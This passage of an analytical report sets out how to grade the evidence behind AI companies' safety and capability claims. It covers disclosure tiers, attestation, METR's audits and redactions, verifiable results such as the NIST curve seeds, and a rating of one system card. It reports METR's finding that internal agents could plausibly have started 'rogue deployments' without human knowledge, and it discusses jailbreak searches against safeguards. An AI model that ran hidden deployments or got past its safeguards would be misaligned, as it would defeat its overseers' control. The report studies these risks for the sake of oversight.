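| **Public** | Publication would not materially increase misuse, security, privacy or legal risks | The prompts, code, scoring rules and model version, with enough instructions for a rerun | Serve as full empirical support |
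| **Controlled** | Publication would be risky, but confidential review is feasible | Everything to a confidential panel or approved auditors; a summary, the reasons for redactions and the scope of the review to the public | Serve as strong but qualified support |
| **Restricted** | Even confidential review isn't feasible | The claim, the reasons for the restriction, and why neither of the other tiers is possible | Provide context or description only |

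Developers must narrow a claim to what reviewers could inspect, which Vishwarupe and colleagues call "right-scaling". If a developer writes that its internal model is below the threshold for helping with biological weapons, but lets nobody outside see the tests, it could still say that it ran them and that its staff judged the results to be below the threshold. It could not use the tests to justify a release. If independent reviewers had seen the tests, and the model was tested without tools, the developer could claim that the model was below the threshold without tools.

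The rule is sensible for reassuring claims but needs an exception for alarming ones. As written, it doesn't let restricted evidence support any claim about whether a model has crossed a threshold. A developer with restricted evidence that its model is dangerous should say so and act on it, even if outsiders can't check the evidence, because an unnecessary precaution usually does much less harm than a missed danger.

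Developers could also abuse the tiers by calling ordinary material too sensitive to share. Reviewers would therefore check the choice of tier, and the confidential panel could move material to the public tier.

### The argument for confidential review, and its critics

The case for these tiers rests on the "evidential inversion", the pattern that less evidence is published for claims on which more depends. Vishwarupe and colleagues rank five types of claim by how much depends on them. For a standard result in image recognition, which ranks lowest, researchers typically publish the code, the model and the test set. For a general benchmark, the prompts are often public. Safety tests usually come with only a summary statistic, and expert attempts to get weapons advice from a model are summarized in a few paragraphs with no procedure. Overall judgments of systemic risk rank highest, and Vishwarupe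 and colleagues rate them as having almost no traceable method.

They argue that this is a failure of measurement as well as openness, because researchers find mistakes by rerunning tests. They cite work showing that differences in attack success rates against models' safeguards often come from measurement choices rather than the attacks. Secrecy makes such mistakes hardest to find in the most important claims.

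The pattern is probably real, and it fits Mahule's finding that safety claims had less support than average. But Vishwarupe and colleagues based the ranking on their own judgment, not on a count of failed reruns. They support it partly with a transparency index on which AI companies averaged 40 out of 100, but that index rates companies, not individual claims. Secrecy also explains only part of the pattern, since normative claims are hard to support even with public tests.

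Critics object that publishing the most important safety tests would help people misuse AI. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that a small, trusted group can examine the material in confidence, as happens with patient data in medical research and with unpatched software flaws. This is a good answer for dangerous test items but a less complete one for trade secrets, because the tiers don't list commercial harm as a reason for withholding evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives both reasons for withholding information: some could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

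A second worry is capture, since few people are qualified to review these claims and many of them have ties to the companies. The proposed panel would have five to seven members serving three-year terms. Members would step aside if they had written a paper with the authors in the past five years or received funding from the company in the past two. Logs would record who opened which files. The main text limits membership to academics and staff of government AI institutes, but an appendix also admits people from evaluators such as METR.

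These rules deal with money and friendship better than with dependence on access. An evaluator that takes no payment may still soften a report because it wants the company to invite it back. A conference panel has less reason to do so, because companies come to it for publication, but it would have much less time. Vishwarupe and colleagues budget 40 to 60 hours per paper, shared among the whole panel. METR's assessment of Anthropic in 2026 took the equivalent of two and a half people for eleven weeks, or about 1,100 hours. A panel could check whether the evidence it is given supports a claim, but it couldn't do an investigation like METR's.

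Stricter rules might also drive companies away from conferences. The reply is that companies already combine public reports with redactions and confidential sharing, and that a claim that fails even confidential review deserves less weight. That is right for readers, but a company can still publish the claim on its own website. The objection matters little for rating system cards, because developers publish them without needing anyone's permission and readers can apply the tiers themselves.

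### Attestation

An attestation is a statement by a named party that it has inspected evidence that is not public. Under STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, a report that withholds a sensitive detail can still get credit for it if an independent party attests to it. Without this rule, responsibly withholding details would lower a developer's score. The attestation must come from an independent party because otherwise any developer could get credit by saying that the missing details were sensitive.

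The attestation covers only the reporting, so the third party may still think the test was poor.

Attestations are most useful when they describe the evidence behind them. METR (2026) did this well in its September summary for Claude Mythos 5.1. Its preliminary assessment relied mainly on background knowledge and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a small number of tests, with access to the model for 10 business days. METR was not paid for the work, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it. These details show readers that the conclusion depends heavily on the accuracy of Anthropic's own figures, which they could not have learned from a bare statement that METR evaluated the model.

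The evidence profile should keep the public rating and put the attestation next to it. For example, an entry might read "Not assessable. An institute that read all the transcripts over two weeks says they support the claim." The profile should also note where the evidence came from, because if two organizations attest to a claim after reading the same table of company scores, neither would notice an error in the table.

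### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations in April 2026. Vishwarupe and colleagues use it as an example because Anthropic disclosed so much about it, publishing a technical report and an updated risk assessment. The UK AI Security Institute and CETaS, a security research center at the Alan Turing Institute, also published work on the model.

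Anthropic redacted key sections of the risk report, and its capability tests relied substantially on internal methods, so outsiders could not reproduce the claims that mattered for safety. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that this problem remains even under the most cooperative disclosure they could find.

The UK institute evaluated the model's hacking abilities, which improves the ratings of claims about those abilities by giving them a third-party source. Its evaluation doesn't cover claims about biology or misalignment, and it doesn't let the public rerun anything. Raters should also check whether each outside organization ran the model itself or analyzed what others had published, because only running the model adds a new measurement.

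### METR's tests at four companies

Between February 16 and March 16, 2026, METR studied AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and to non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that the internal agents it assessed at AI companies plausibly could have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop. This conclusion is about the companies' agents as a group, not any particular model.

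METR's report states that, except where it says otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. This is much more useful than silence, because readers can't judge the importance of a passage they haven't seen. But METR acknowledges that the statement relies on its own judgment, since the companies also removed several interesting supporting details that it didn't consider important enough to mention.

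The companies had no right to approve the report as a whole, but they could leave the project without anyone announcing it at any point before they approved the use of their information. If a company had left because it expected embarrassing findings, the companies in the report would look better than the industry as a whole. Nothing suggests that this happened, but readers can't rule it out.

METR also says that its working relationships with the companies affected its decisions. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, sometimes left out unflattering points that were neither firmly defensible nor central to the assessment, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions. These choices are understandable in a voluntary pilot, but they make the lack of criticism of a company weak evidence that METR found nothing to criticize.

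### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The redactions mattered far more in November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. The team took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

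Brinsa reports that most of the team thought Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. A multiple near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The public part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. In the main analysis, the index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

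That interval understates the total uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate was 1.4 when the team included models from all developers.

The profile for the main conclusion might look like this:

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| **Statistical support** | Moderate for "faster than before", because the main interval lies wholly above 1; weak for "at least twice as fast" |
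| **Reproducibility** | Weak: outsiders can't run the internal models or see much of the data |
| **Independence** | Anthropic produced the scores; METR controlled the analysis, but Anthropic could redact the report |
| **Traceability** | Not assessable: Anthropic withheld most of the key evidence |
| **Relevance** | Moderate: the benchmarks cover well-specified tasks, but many are close to saturated |

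The evaluators analyzed Anthropic's records but did not run the unreleased models, so the independence of their analysis needs to be described separately from that of the data. According to Brinsa, they neither asked for nor received access to the models. An error in the company's scores could therefore have carried over into their results.

The estimate of how much AI contributed is harder to check. The team attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic staff disagreed about the figure. Some of the evidence for choosing between explanations is redacted. The 80% figure is best treated as the opinion of well-informed people.

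The assessment also differs from the confidential review in the controlled tier. METR drew its own conclusion from evidence it had seen, and no other independent group has checked whether that evidence supports it. In September, Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside scientists may have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should depend on their judgment as little as possible. Publishing the evidence also lets others tell which evaluators are good. Cotra works at METR, and the November report falls short of this standard, though its writers are not at fault.

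Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said they protected details that were commercially sensitive and might speed up other laboratories. The redactions could plausibly slow competitors, which might reduce the danger from a race and would also protect Anthropic's lead. A second evaluator with access to the full version could check the conclusion without revealing the details to rivals. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the redactions were worth accepting to get the report, but suggests that Congress should ask for the full version.

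Comparing the public and private versions of a claim is one of the most useful things a third party can do. In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure was more likely lower than higher, but could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private report's figures that one indicator implied 1.97. The public wording was accurate, but it made the company sound further from 2, and more certain, than it was.

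### Judging redactions

The number of redactions is a poor guide to how much a company is hiding. Three of METR's projects in 2026 show why.

| Project | What METR saw | What the company could do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests at four companies, February to March | Internal models and non-public information | Redact its own information, or leave silently | No important redactions except where noted |
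| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto the review or redact any part | No redactions |
| Assessment of acceleration at Anthropic, November | Extensive internal data, and interviews | Redact non-public information | Most of the key evidence redacted |

The October review gave Anthropic the most control over publication, yet it had no redactions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that they worked only from the risk report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. The November team had more to redact because it saw far more confidential material. A company could easily avoid redactions by not showing evaluators anything confidential.

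A useful review of redactions covers the reasons for them, how they are labelled and what effect they have. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers the first two. Its reviewers had both the redacted and unredacted drafts, and they found that Anthropic's public reasons justified the redactions and that it had marked them accurately. In March 2026, METR again reviewed an unredacted version of a report, this time on Claude Opus 4.6, and described the redactions separately from its criticisms of the reasoning. This separation is worth copying because a justified redaction can hide a weak argument.

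Sato gives a good example of redactions that did not affect the conclusions, from METR's work on GPT-5. The redactions covered details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. In November 2026 the evaluators could not say that the conclusions were unaffected, so they published a table of the kinds of evidence they had seen but could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the table included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

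A report can leave out evidence without marking a redaction. When METR reviewed the automation section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found no specific redactions that it was asked to comment on. But the section relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey that the public couldn't see, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out. Raters should therefore look for any missing evidence that a claim depends on, whether or not it is marked as redacted.

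Companies can also drop planned checks. Bot Mutiny reports that the November project was meant to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but that Anthropic dropped this check before the evaluators had reached a conclusion. The profile should mention the dropped check and mark any claim about that division "not assessable".

### Reporting rules and later revisions

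Governments can receive evidence that the public doesn't. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so they are of little use to ordinary readers.

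The EU's AI Act mainly applies once a company places a model on the EU market. Its introductory text excludes models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. People could disagree about whether this exclusion covers a model that writes much of a company's software.

Raters should revisit a profile when the model or the evidence becomes public. Outsiders may then be able to rerun the tests, but someone must first confirm that the released version is the one the developer tested, perhaps with a fingerprint like the one FlashProve uses. If the versions differ, the old rating doesn't apply to the released one.

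Information about unreleased models can also change conclusions about the rate of progress. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Including the recent internal models makes a lasting acceleration look more likely and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 had been low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anyone who rated the August report when it came out should add this finding as a dated note and leave the original rating unchanged.

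## Claims whose outputs can be checked although the system is withheld

Outsiders can sometimes check a result from a model they cannot use. If a secret program outputs the claim that 8,051 equals 83 × 97, anyone can confirm it by multiplying, without knowing anything about the program. Many answers in mathematics and cryptography are likewise much easier to check than to find. In 2026, AI companies announced several such results from internal models.

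These announcements usually combine four claims, and the output by itself can settle only the claim of correctness.

| Claim | What it asserts | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| **Correctness** | The result is right | The output itself |
| **Authorship** | The model produced it | The model's original output and a transcript |
| **Effort** | The model needed only a stated amount of human help and time | Every prompt, including those from abandoned attempts, and a log of the running time |
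| **Generality** | The model would succeed on similar problems | Its results on a set of problems that someone fixed in advance |

### The elliptic-curve seeds

Websites and software rely on elliptic curves, a type of equation, for digital signatures. In 2000, NIST published a set of standard curves, many of which come with a seed, a 160-bit number that a hash function turns into one of the curve's coefficients. The hash prevents designers from choosing the coefficient directly, but they could still try many seeds and keep one that gave a secretly weak curve. The US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without saying where they came from. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best story was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had hashed a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

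In October 2026, Anthropic announced that an internal version of Claude had found the real source, an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. The NSA's program gave the generator the time in seconds since 1970, then drew 20 bytes at a time until it found a seed that produced a valid curve. For P-256, one of the most widely used curves, the starting time was August 16, 1997, and the published seed was the 1,842nd candidate.

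*What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026) explains how Claude reached the solution. Claude guessed that a program from the 1990s would have used a generator from the C standard library. In some seeds, the top bit of every 32-bit block was zero. This would happen by chance in about one in 5,810 cases, but it fits the lrand48 generator, whose outputs have only 31 bits. The generator can be run backward as easily as forward, so Claude could recover the starting times.

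The claim that the answer is correct is about as well supported as such claims get. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for the answer in 2023. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes rewriting the algorithm in another programming language to verify the result, and lists the starting times so that others can check it too.

A rough calculation shows why the match can't be luck. Two years contain about 63 million seconds. With 10,000 candidates for each starting time, the method can produce about 6 × 10¹¹ numbers, out of 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible seeds. The chance that a particular seed would be among them by accident is about 1 in 2 × 10³⁶. Hidden attempts can ruin a claim about a benchmark score, but here the conclusion would hardly change even if Claude had tried a million other generators first.

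Whether the NSA planted a weakness is a separate question that takes some argument to answer. Valsorda calculates that even if the NSA had picked freely among all starting times in 1997 and 1998, and among the first 16 suitable candidates for each, it would have had only about a billion options (30 bits of freedom). The best-known proposal for how it could have rigged the curves used 70 bits. Valsorda concludes that the finding completely rules out that method.

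The NSA's program passed over about half of the seeds that look valid, and nobody knows why. Antipov (2026), in *Claude за полчаса раскрыл тайну чисел от АНБ*, adds that the seed of another curve, B-163, is still unexplained, as are the base points (another published parameter) of four of the main curves. An inventory should therefore word the correctness claim narrowly, as "these ten seeds came from this generator" rather than "Claude explained the NIST curves".

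Valsorda's check doesn't bear on the other three claims. The post credits ten Anthropic employees with solving the puzzle and doesn't describe Claude's part in it. Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, reports that an employee gave Claude the problem without mentioning the joke theory, and both Faridi and Antipov report that the solution took under half an hour. Both were relaying Anthropic's account, so they aren't independent sources for the time.

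The half-hour figure also depends on when timing began. Owen notes that Anthropic employees had already tried the joke theory and failed. Leaving a failed theory out of the prompt may have helped Claude, and a reader would need the full transcript to judge how much. The effort claim should be rated separately from the seeds because it is first-party and outsiders can't rerun it, though there is no particular reason to doubt the company's account.

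### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A carefully scaled square grid gives slightly more than n pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that the maximum is n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's proof gives arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014.

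The proof builds on the grid. Suppose W is a large set of points from some number system, and U is a set of numbers in that system with absolute value 1. Adding a member of U to a point moves it exactly one unit, so each member of U creates up to |W| pairs, and the total is roughly ½ × |U| × |W|. To beat Erdős's limit, U has to grow as fast as some fixed power of the number of points. U grows too slowly in the ordinary grid, so the model used a sequence of increasingly complicated number systems in which it grows fast enough.

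*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter, human-verified version of the proof, with comments from each of the nine mathematicians. OpenAI solicited the paper, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. That would be a reason to lower the independence rating of a private safety test, but it matters little here because the proof is public and any specialist can check it for mistakes.

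The number of names is a poor measure of how thoroughly anyone checked the proof. One of the nine, the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers, writes that he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess it in detail. Another, Daniel Litt, says OpenAI asked him to check that the proof was correct because he knew the relevant theory. Thomas Bloom calls the original proof "completely valid".

There is less evidence on authorship and effort. According to a footnote in the paper, the model generated the mathematics "in one shot", and people then improved the exposition using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The published file is therefore not the model's raw output. OpenAI released only an abridged version of the model's reasoning. The company says the model was built for general use, without special software for searching through proof strategies.

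"One shot" suggests that nobody coached the model along the way. It doesn't tell readers how many shots OpenAI took.

| Claim | Elliptic-curve seeds | Unit distance conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| **Correctness** | Settled: anyone can regenerate the seeds | Settled: the proof is public, and specialists have checked it |
| **Authorship** | The company's account | The company's account, with abridged reasoning |
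| **Effort** | Under half an hour, by the company's account | "One shot", by the company's account |
| **Generality** | One puzzle | One problem from a collection of unstated size |

### What a proof assistant adds

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. Someone first has to write the proof in a formal language such as Lean, which can be an enormous job. Epoch AI gives the unit distance proof as an example. The prose version was 18 pages, and a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. Most of the difference came from one deep theorem that the prose version could cite. Lean's library didn't contain it, so the Lean version had to derive it from first principles.

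Readers of a Lean proof have to trust the checking program and confirm that the formal statement at the end means the same as the conjecture in English, but they don't need to follow the 1.2 million lines. Comparing the two statements is manageable for unit distances, because the formal one involves only points, distances and a count. It would be much harder for a theorem whose definitions take pages.

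Checking a proof with a proof assistant further strengthens the evidence for the correctness claim but not for the other three, because Lean accepts a valid proof whether a model wrote it in an hour or a team of people spent a year on it.

### Success rates

OpenAI found the unit distance proof while testing its model on a collection of Erdős problems. In its announcement, OpenAI didn't report how many problems were in the collection or how the model did on the rest. If the model solved only this one, its success rate would be 10% on a collection of 10 problems but 0.2% on a collection of 500.

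A model with a chance p of solving each of N problems will solve at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, by the same arithmetic as for tests that find no failures. To have a 50% chance of solving at least one, a model needs a 6.7% chance on each problem if it tries 10, but only 0.07% if it tries 1,000. The same announcement that a model solved a problem could therefore come from models whose success rates differ by a factor of about 100.

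After verifying the proof, OpenAI tested how often its models solved the same problem with varying amounts of computing, and published the results. These are useful evidence of how reliably the models can repeat a known success. But OpenAI chose the problem because a model had already solved it, so the results can't be used as a success rate for the whole collection.

A list of problems fixed in advance avoids this. On one such list of open Erdős problems, with a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and four other AI systems scored 0%. These success rates are much less exciting than a famous proof, but they are what a research group considering such a system would want to know. They don't apply to OpenAI's internal model from May, which may be better or worse and may have had a far larger budget.

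The result is weaker evidence about problems that need a wholly new idea than about problems that reward broad knowledge and patience. An AI with both has an advantage on the second kind. Bloom suggests that people missed the disproof because it took an unlikely combination of circumstances. A good mathematician had to spend a long time on the problem, try seriously to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, persist with generalizing the old grid, and know the relevant number theory. Gowers still expects AI to solve many harder problems soon.

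OpenAI suggests that the ability to keep a long argument coherent would also be useful in biology, engineering and medicine. This may well be true, but the evidence for it has to come from tests in those fields.

### Grading autonomy and significance

An evidence profile should grade autonomy and significance separately, because a result can be important even if people did most of the work, and an AI can prove something trivial without help.

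The best basis for an autonomy grade is a record of who contributed what. For the unit distance result, much of it is public.

| Contribution | Who made it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | OpenAI, as part of a collection | OpenAI |
| Finding the construction and proof | The internal model | OpenAI, with abridged reasoning |
| Improving the exposition | People using Codex | Alon and colleagues |
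| Simplifying the proof to use a single prime number | Sawin, after reading the model's proof | Alon and colleagues |
| Showing that δ can be 0.014 | Sawin | OpenAI |

Three grades are probably enough. A result is autonomous if people only posed the problem and checked the answer, collaborative if they also supplied ideas or chose between approaches, and assisted if they did the main work themselves. The original proof is autonomous by OpenAI's account, and the shorter proof is collaborative. Alon and colleagues thank ChatGPT for help in finding a convenient reference, which makes their result assisted.

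Encouragement is harder to classify. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to find better attacks on two cryptographic algorithms. The model sometimes stopped early, and the human operator did little more than tell it to keep trying. The record should include such messages because they convey a judgment that the problem deserves more effort, even though they contain no mathematics.

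Significance has no single measure. Erdős offered $500 for a proof or disproof of the conjecture, which roughly indicates how much he cared about it. Gowers says he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation. Bloom asks whether mathematicians learn something new from a proof, and for this one his answer is "a moderated yes". The proof shows that number theory is more useful in geometry than people suspected, but it introduces no powerful new geometric tools.

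Difficulty is different again. Gowers describes an idea from his research group, which measures a proof by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits to write down and the expert then needs time t to finish, the difficulty is roughly:

2ᵏ + t

The term 2ᵏ is there because an expert without the hints could try every possible sequence of k bits. For the unit distance proof, the hints might begin with "look for a counterexample". That is only one bit, but Gowers would count it as more because it was so surprising. If an expert had given the conjecture a 5% chance of being false, for example, learning that it was false would count as log₂(1/0.05), or about 4.3 bits.

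Gowers guesses that the full set of hints would be fairly short, and shorter than the set for the human proof that solved a closely related Erdős problem. He calls this wild speculation, and nobody can yet calculate the measure for a real proof. The measure is still useful for thinking about what a model did, because it separates a problem's fame from the number of surprising steps in its solution.

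### Why safety claims are harder to settle

The seeds and the proof both settle claims that something exists, either a starting time that regenerates a seed or an arrangement with more pairs than Erdős thought possible. One example is enough to prove a claim of this kind. Most safety claims are that something won't happen, or will happen only rarely, and no single output can establish that. A reader who confirms that a model refused one request still knows almost nothing about how it will respond to the next.

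Outputs are much better evidence that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. If a withheld model produces a new attack on a signature scheme, cryptographers can check the attack without access to the model. If the claim that the model produced it is also true, they learn that the model can produce such attacks, at least with the help it had. The absence of an attack is much less informative, because the model may have a capability that testing failed to draw out.

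Some outputs that would settle a claim, such as working instructions for a biological weapon, are too dangerous to publish, so the public would again depend on an attestation.

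## A worked assessment of one system card

Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026, the day it released the model. Five claims from the card's executive summary are a fair test of the procedure because they range from a routine comparison of test scores to a judgment about catastrophic risk.

The ratings below are a first pass, based on the summary, Anthropic's other publications and METR's account of its own tests. Anthropic gives no item counts or intervals for these claims in the summary, but such figures usually appear in a card's detailed sections. "Not assessable" means that a rater should check those sections for the information, not that Anthropic withheld it.

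The second column shows the label that a hurried reader might have chosen.

| Claim | Single verdict | Statistical support | Reproducibility | Provenance | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1.** Election integrity results are slightly below Opus 5's but within the margin of error | Supported | Not assessable: a margin but no figures | Not assessable: the model is public, but the test may not be | First-party; summary only | Strong: the claim only restates a result |
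| **2.** Anthropic has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak | Partly supported | Not assessable: no count of attempts | Weak: outsiders can't repeat a search without a description of it | Not assessable: no testers named | Moderate: depends on how hard the testers looked |
| **3.** Outside testing is consistent with Anthropic's view of the model's AI research ability | Well supported | Weak: METR used five tasks | Moderate: some tasks build on public material | Partly independent: unpaid, but Anthropic could edit the text | Moderate: research tasks, but no test of the company's threshold |
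| **4.** A variant with reduced safety training is more capable than Opus 5 in a simulated influence campaign | Supported | Not assessable: no scores or runs | Weak: outsiders can't use the variant | First-party; summary only | Strong for the simulation, weak for the released model |
| **5.** The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low | Unsubstantiated | Not applicable to the overall judgment | Weak: part of the evidence is internal | First-party; METR reviewed the argument in October | Weak: several steps rest on untested assumptions |

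### Election integrity

Anthropic describes the election results as "slightly lower than Claude Opus 5 but within the margin of error". This is a descriptive claim.

The claim's scope has to be partly inferred from the July card for Opus 5. In that card, Anthropic introduced a new set of multi-turn election conversations and counted failed and borderline responses. Unless the company said otherwise, it ran the July tests on the final version of the model with safeguards on. If the September test followed the same conventions, the claim covers Opus 5.5 roughly as released. But Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where a system prompt includes safety instructions, than through the API (the interface for software developers) without a system prompt, so a full scope statement would say which setup the election result describes.

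Even without figures, the wording puts a rough limit on how much worse the new model could be. If the margin on the difference between the two scores is 3 points, the measured drop must be less than 3, and the true drop could be up to 3 points larger, or almost 6. If Anthropic instead meant a 3-point margin on each score, the margin on the difference would be about 4.2 points for separate sets of conversations, and the true drop could be just over 7.

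The strength of the evidence also depends on the size of the test. If the pass rate fell from 96% to 94% with 200 separate conversations per model, the 95% interval for the change would run from a fall of 6.3 points to a rise of 2.3. With 2,000 per model, it would run from a fall of 3.3 points to a fall of 0.7, and the same two scores would be evidence of a real decline.

Raters could easily disagree about this claim even once they had the figures. One might read Anthropic as saying only that the drop is smaller than the margin, and rate the statistical support as strong. Another might read the sentence as reassurance that the model is no worse, and rate the support as weak because the summary doesn't define "no worse". These are different claims, so the inventory should list both.

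The most useful addition would be the interval for the difference or, failing that, the number of conversations. Anthropic's launch page, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), gives a count of this kind for a coding task. The model succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts to cut loading times across a web app. If those attempts were independent, readers can work out that the success rate on that task is probably between 87% and 99.6%.

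Readers also need to know whether both models ran under the same settings. Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, found this information missing from the launch page's benchmark table. The page lists maximum effort as the test setting, where effort controls how much the model reasons, but doesn't specify the effort level behind the Opus 5 scores. On one science benchmark, the score rose from 29.0% to 58.7%. Maier makes no accusation and says the gap could reflect a remarkable improvement or an unfavorable setting for the older model. The same question applies to the safety comparisons in claims 1 and 4, and one sentence in the card would answer it.

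### The search for jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are supposed to prevent. Anthropic writes, "We have not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak." This sentence ends the summary's paragraph on cybersecurity, so it probably refers to jailbreaks of the safeguards against hacking. A rater would need Anthropic's definition of "critical" to know what the claim rules out.

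The safeguards may soon change. Anthropic says it has "temporarily" adopted a wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it works to reduce false positives, which are harmless requests that its screening classifiers wrongly block. If the testers attacked the stricter setting, their result may not hold once Anthropic relaxes it. The profile should record which setting the testers attacked and mark the claim for review when that setting changes.

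It is also unclear how much of the search was new. Anthropic used almost the same sentence in its September 1 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and it describes the Opus 5.5 safeguards as comparably robust to those on Fable 5.1. Both sentences could come from a single round of testing, or Anthropic could have repeated the search for Opus 5.5, which would be stronger evidence.

If 300 separate attempts to break a safeguard all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 1% per attempt, using the usual 95% confidence limit. A safeguard has to withstand everyone who attacks it, and one person who finds a jailbreak can share it. At a 1% success rate, if 100 equally capable attackers each made one attempt, there would be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded.

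The relevance rating depends on how literally the rater takes the sentence. Read literally, it covers only what Anthropic has found, and any serious search is highly relevant to that. The same search is much less relevant to what attackers will find later, which is what someone deciding whether to rely on the safeguards wants to know. "Moderate" is a compromise that a rater should replace with two separate ratings if a decision depends on it.

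The number of separate attempts the testers made would help more than any other figure. The hours they spent would be a good second choice, because a hundred casual attempts may be weaker evidence than ten by experts who each worked for a week.

### Outside testing of AI research ability

Anthropic judges Opus 5.5 to be about as good at AI research as Mythos 5.1, or slightly better, but far from able to substitute for the company's scientists and engineers. It also says its internal measures don't show that AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. It adds, "External testing produced findings consistent with this determination."

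This claim is the most likely to be overrated, because it mentions outsiders. The launch page lists METR and a company called Frontier Design among the testers, but the summary doesn't specify whose findings the claim refers to. The ratings in the table are for METR's work, which is the easiest for readers to examine.

METR asked whether using Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR had API access for 10 business days and tested the model on five tasks. One was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition in training a small language model quickly. Another tested reasoning on a set of conceptual arguments.

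Five tasks are a small sample for a general conclusion about research, however many times METR ran each one. If a hypothetical model matched an expert on none of the five, and the tasks were a random sample of research work, the model might still match experts on up to 45% of such work. METR chose long, difficult tasks, which makes them more informative than a random sample, but the profile should record that under relevance.

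Testing the finished model alone also can't show whether AI had sped up the development of Opus 5.5, which was METR's second question. Answering that requires internal records or interviews about what happened inside the company in the preceding months.

METR also states that it did not set out to verify claims about any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies, so "consistent with" is accurate but weak. If the findings would have been nearly as likely had Anthropic been wrong, they are little evidence that it was right. A rater might reasonably lower relevance to weak for this reason. Another could defend "moderate", because METR's questions are close to the ones Anthropic has to answer to make its judgment.

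METR's work here counts as "partly independent" under its terms, but that category covers quite different arrangements. For this system card, METR was unpaid and signed off on the final text. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. OpenAI gave METR the model's unedited reasoning and a "railfree" version as well as the final one. A reader who saw only "partly independent" would miss the stricter approval and wider access in the OpenAI evaluation.

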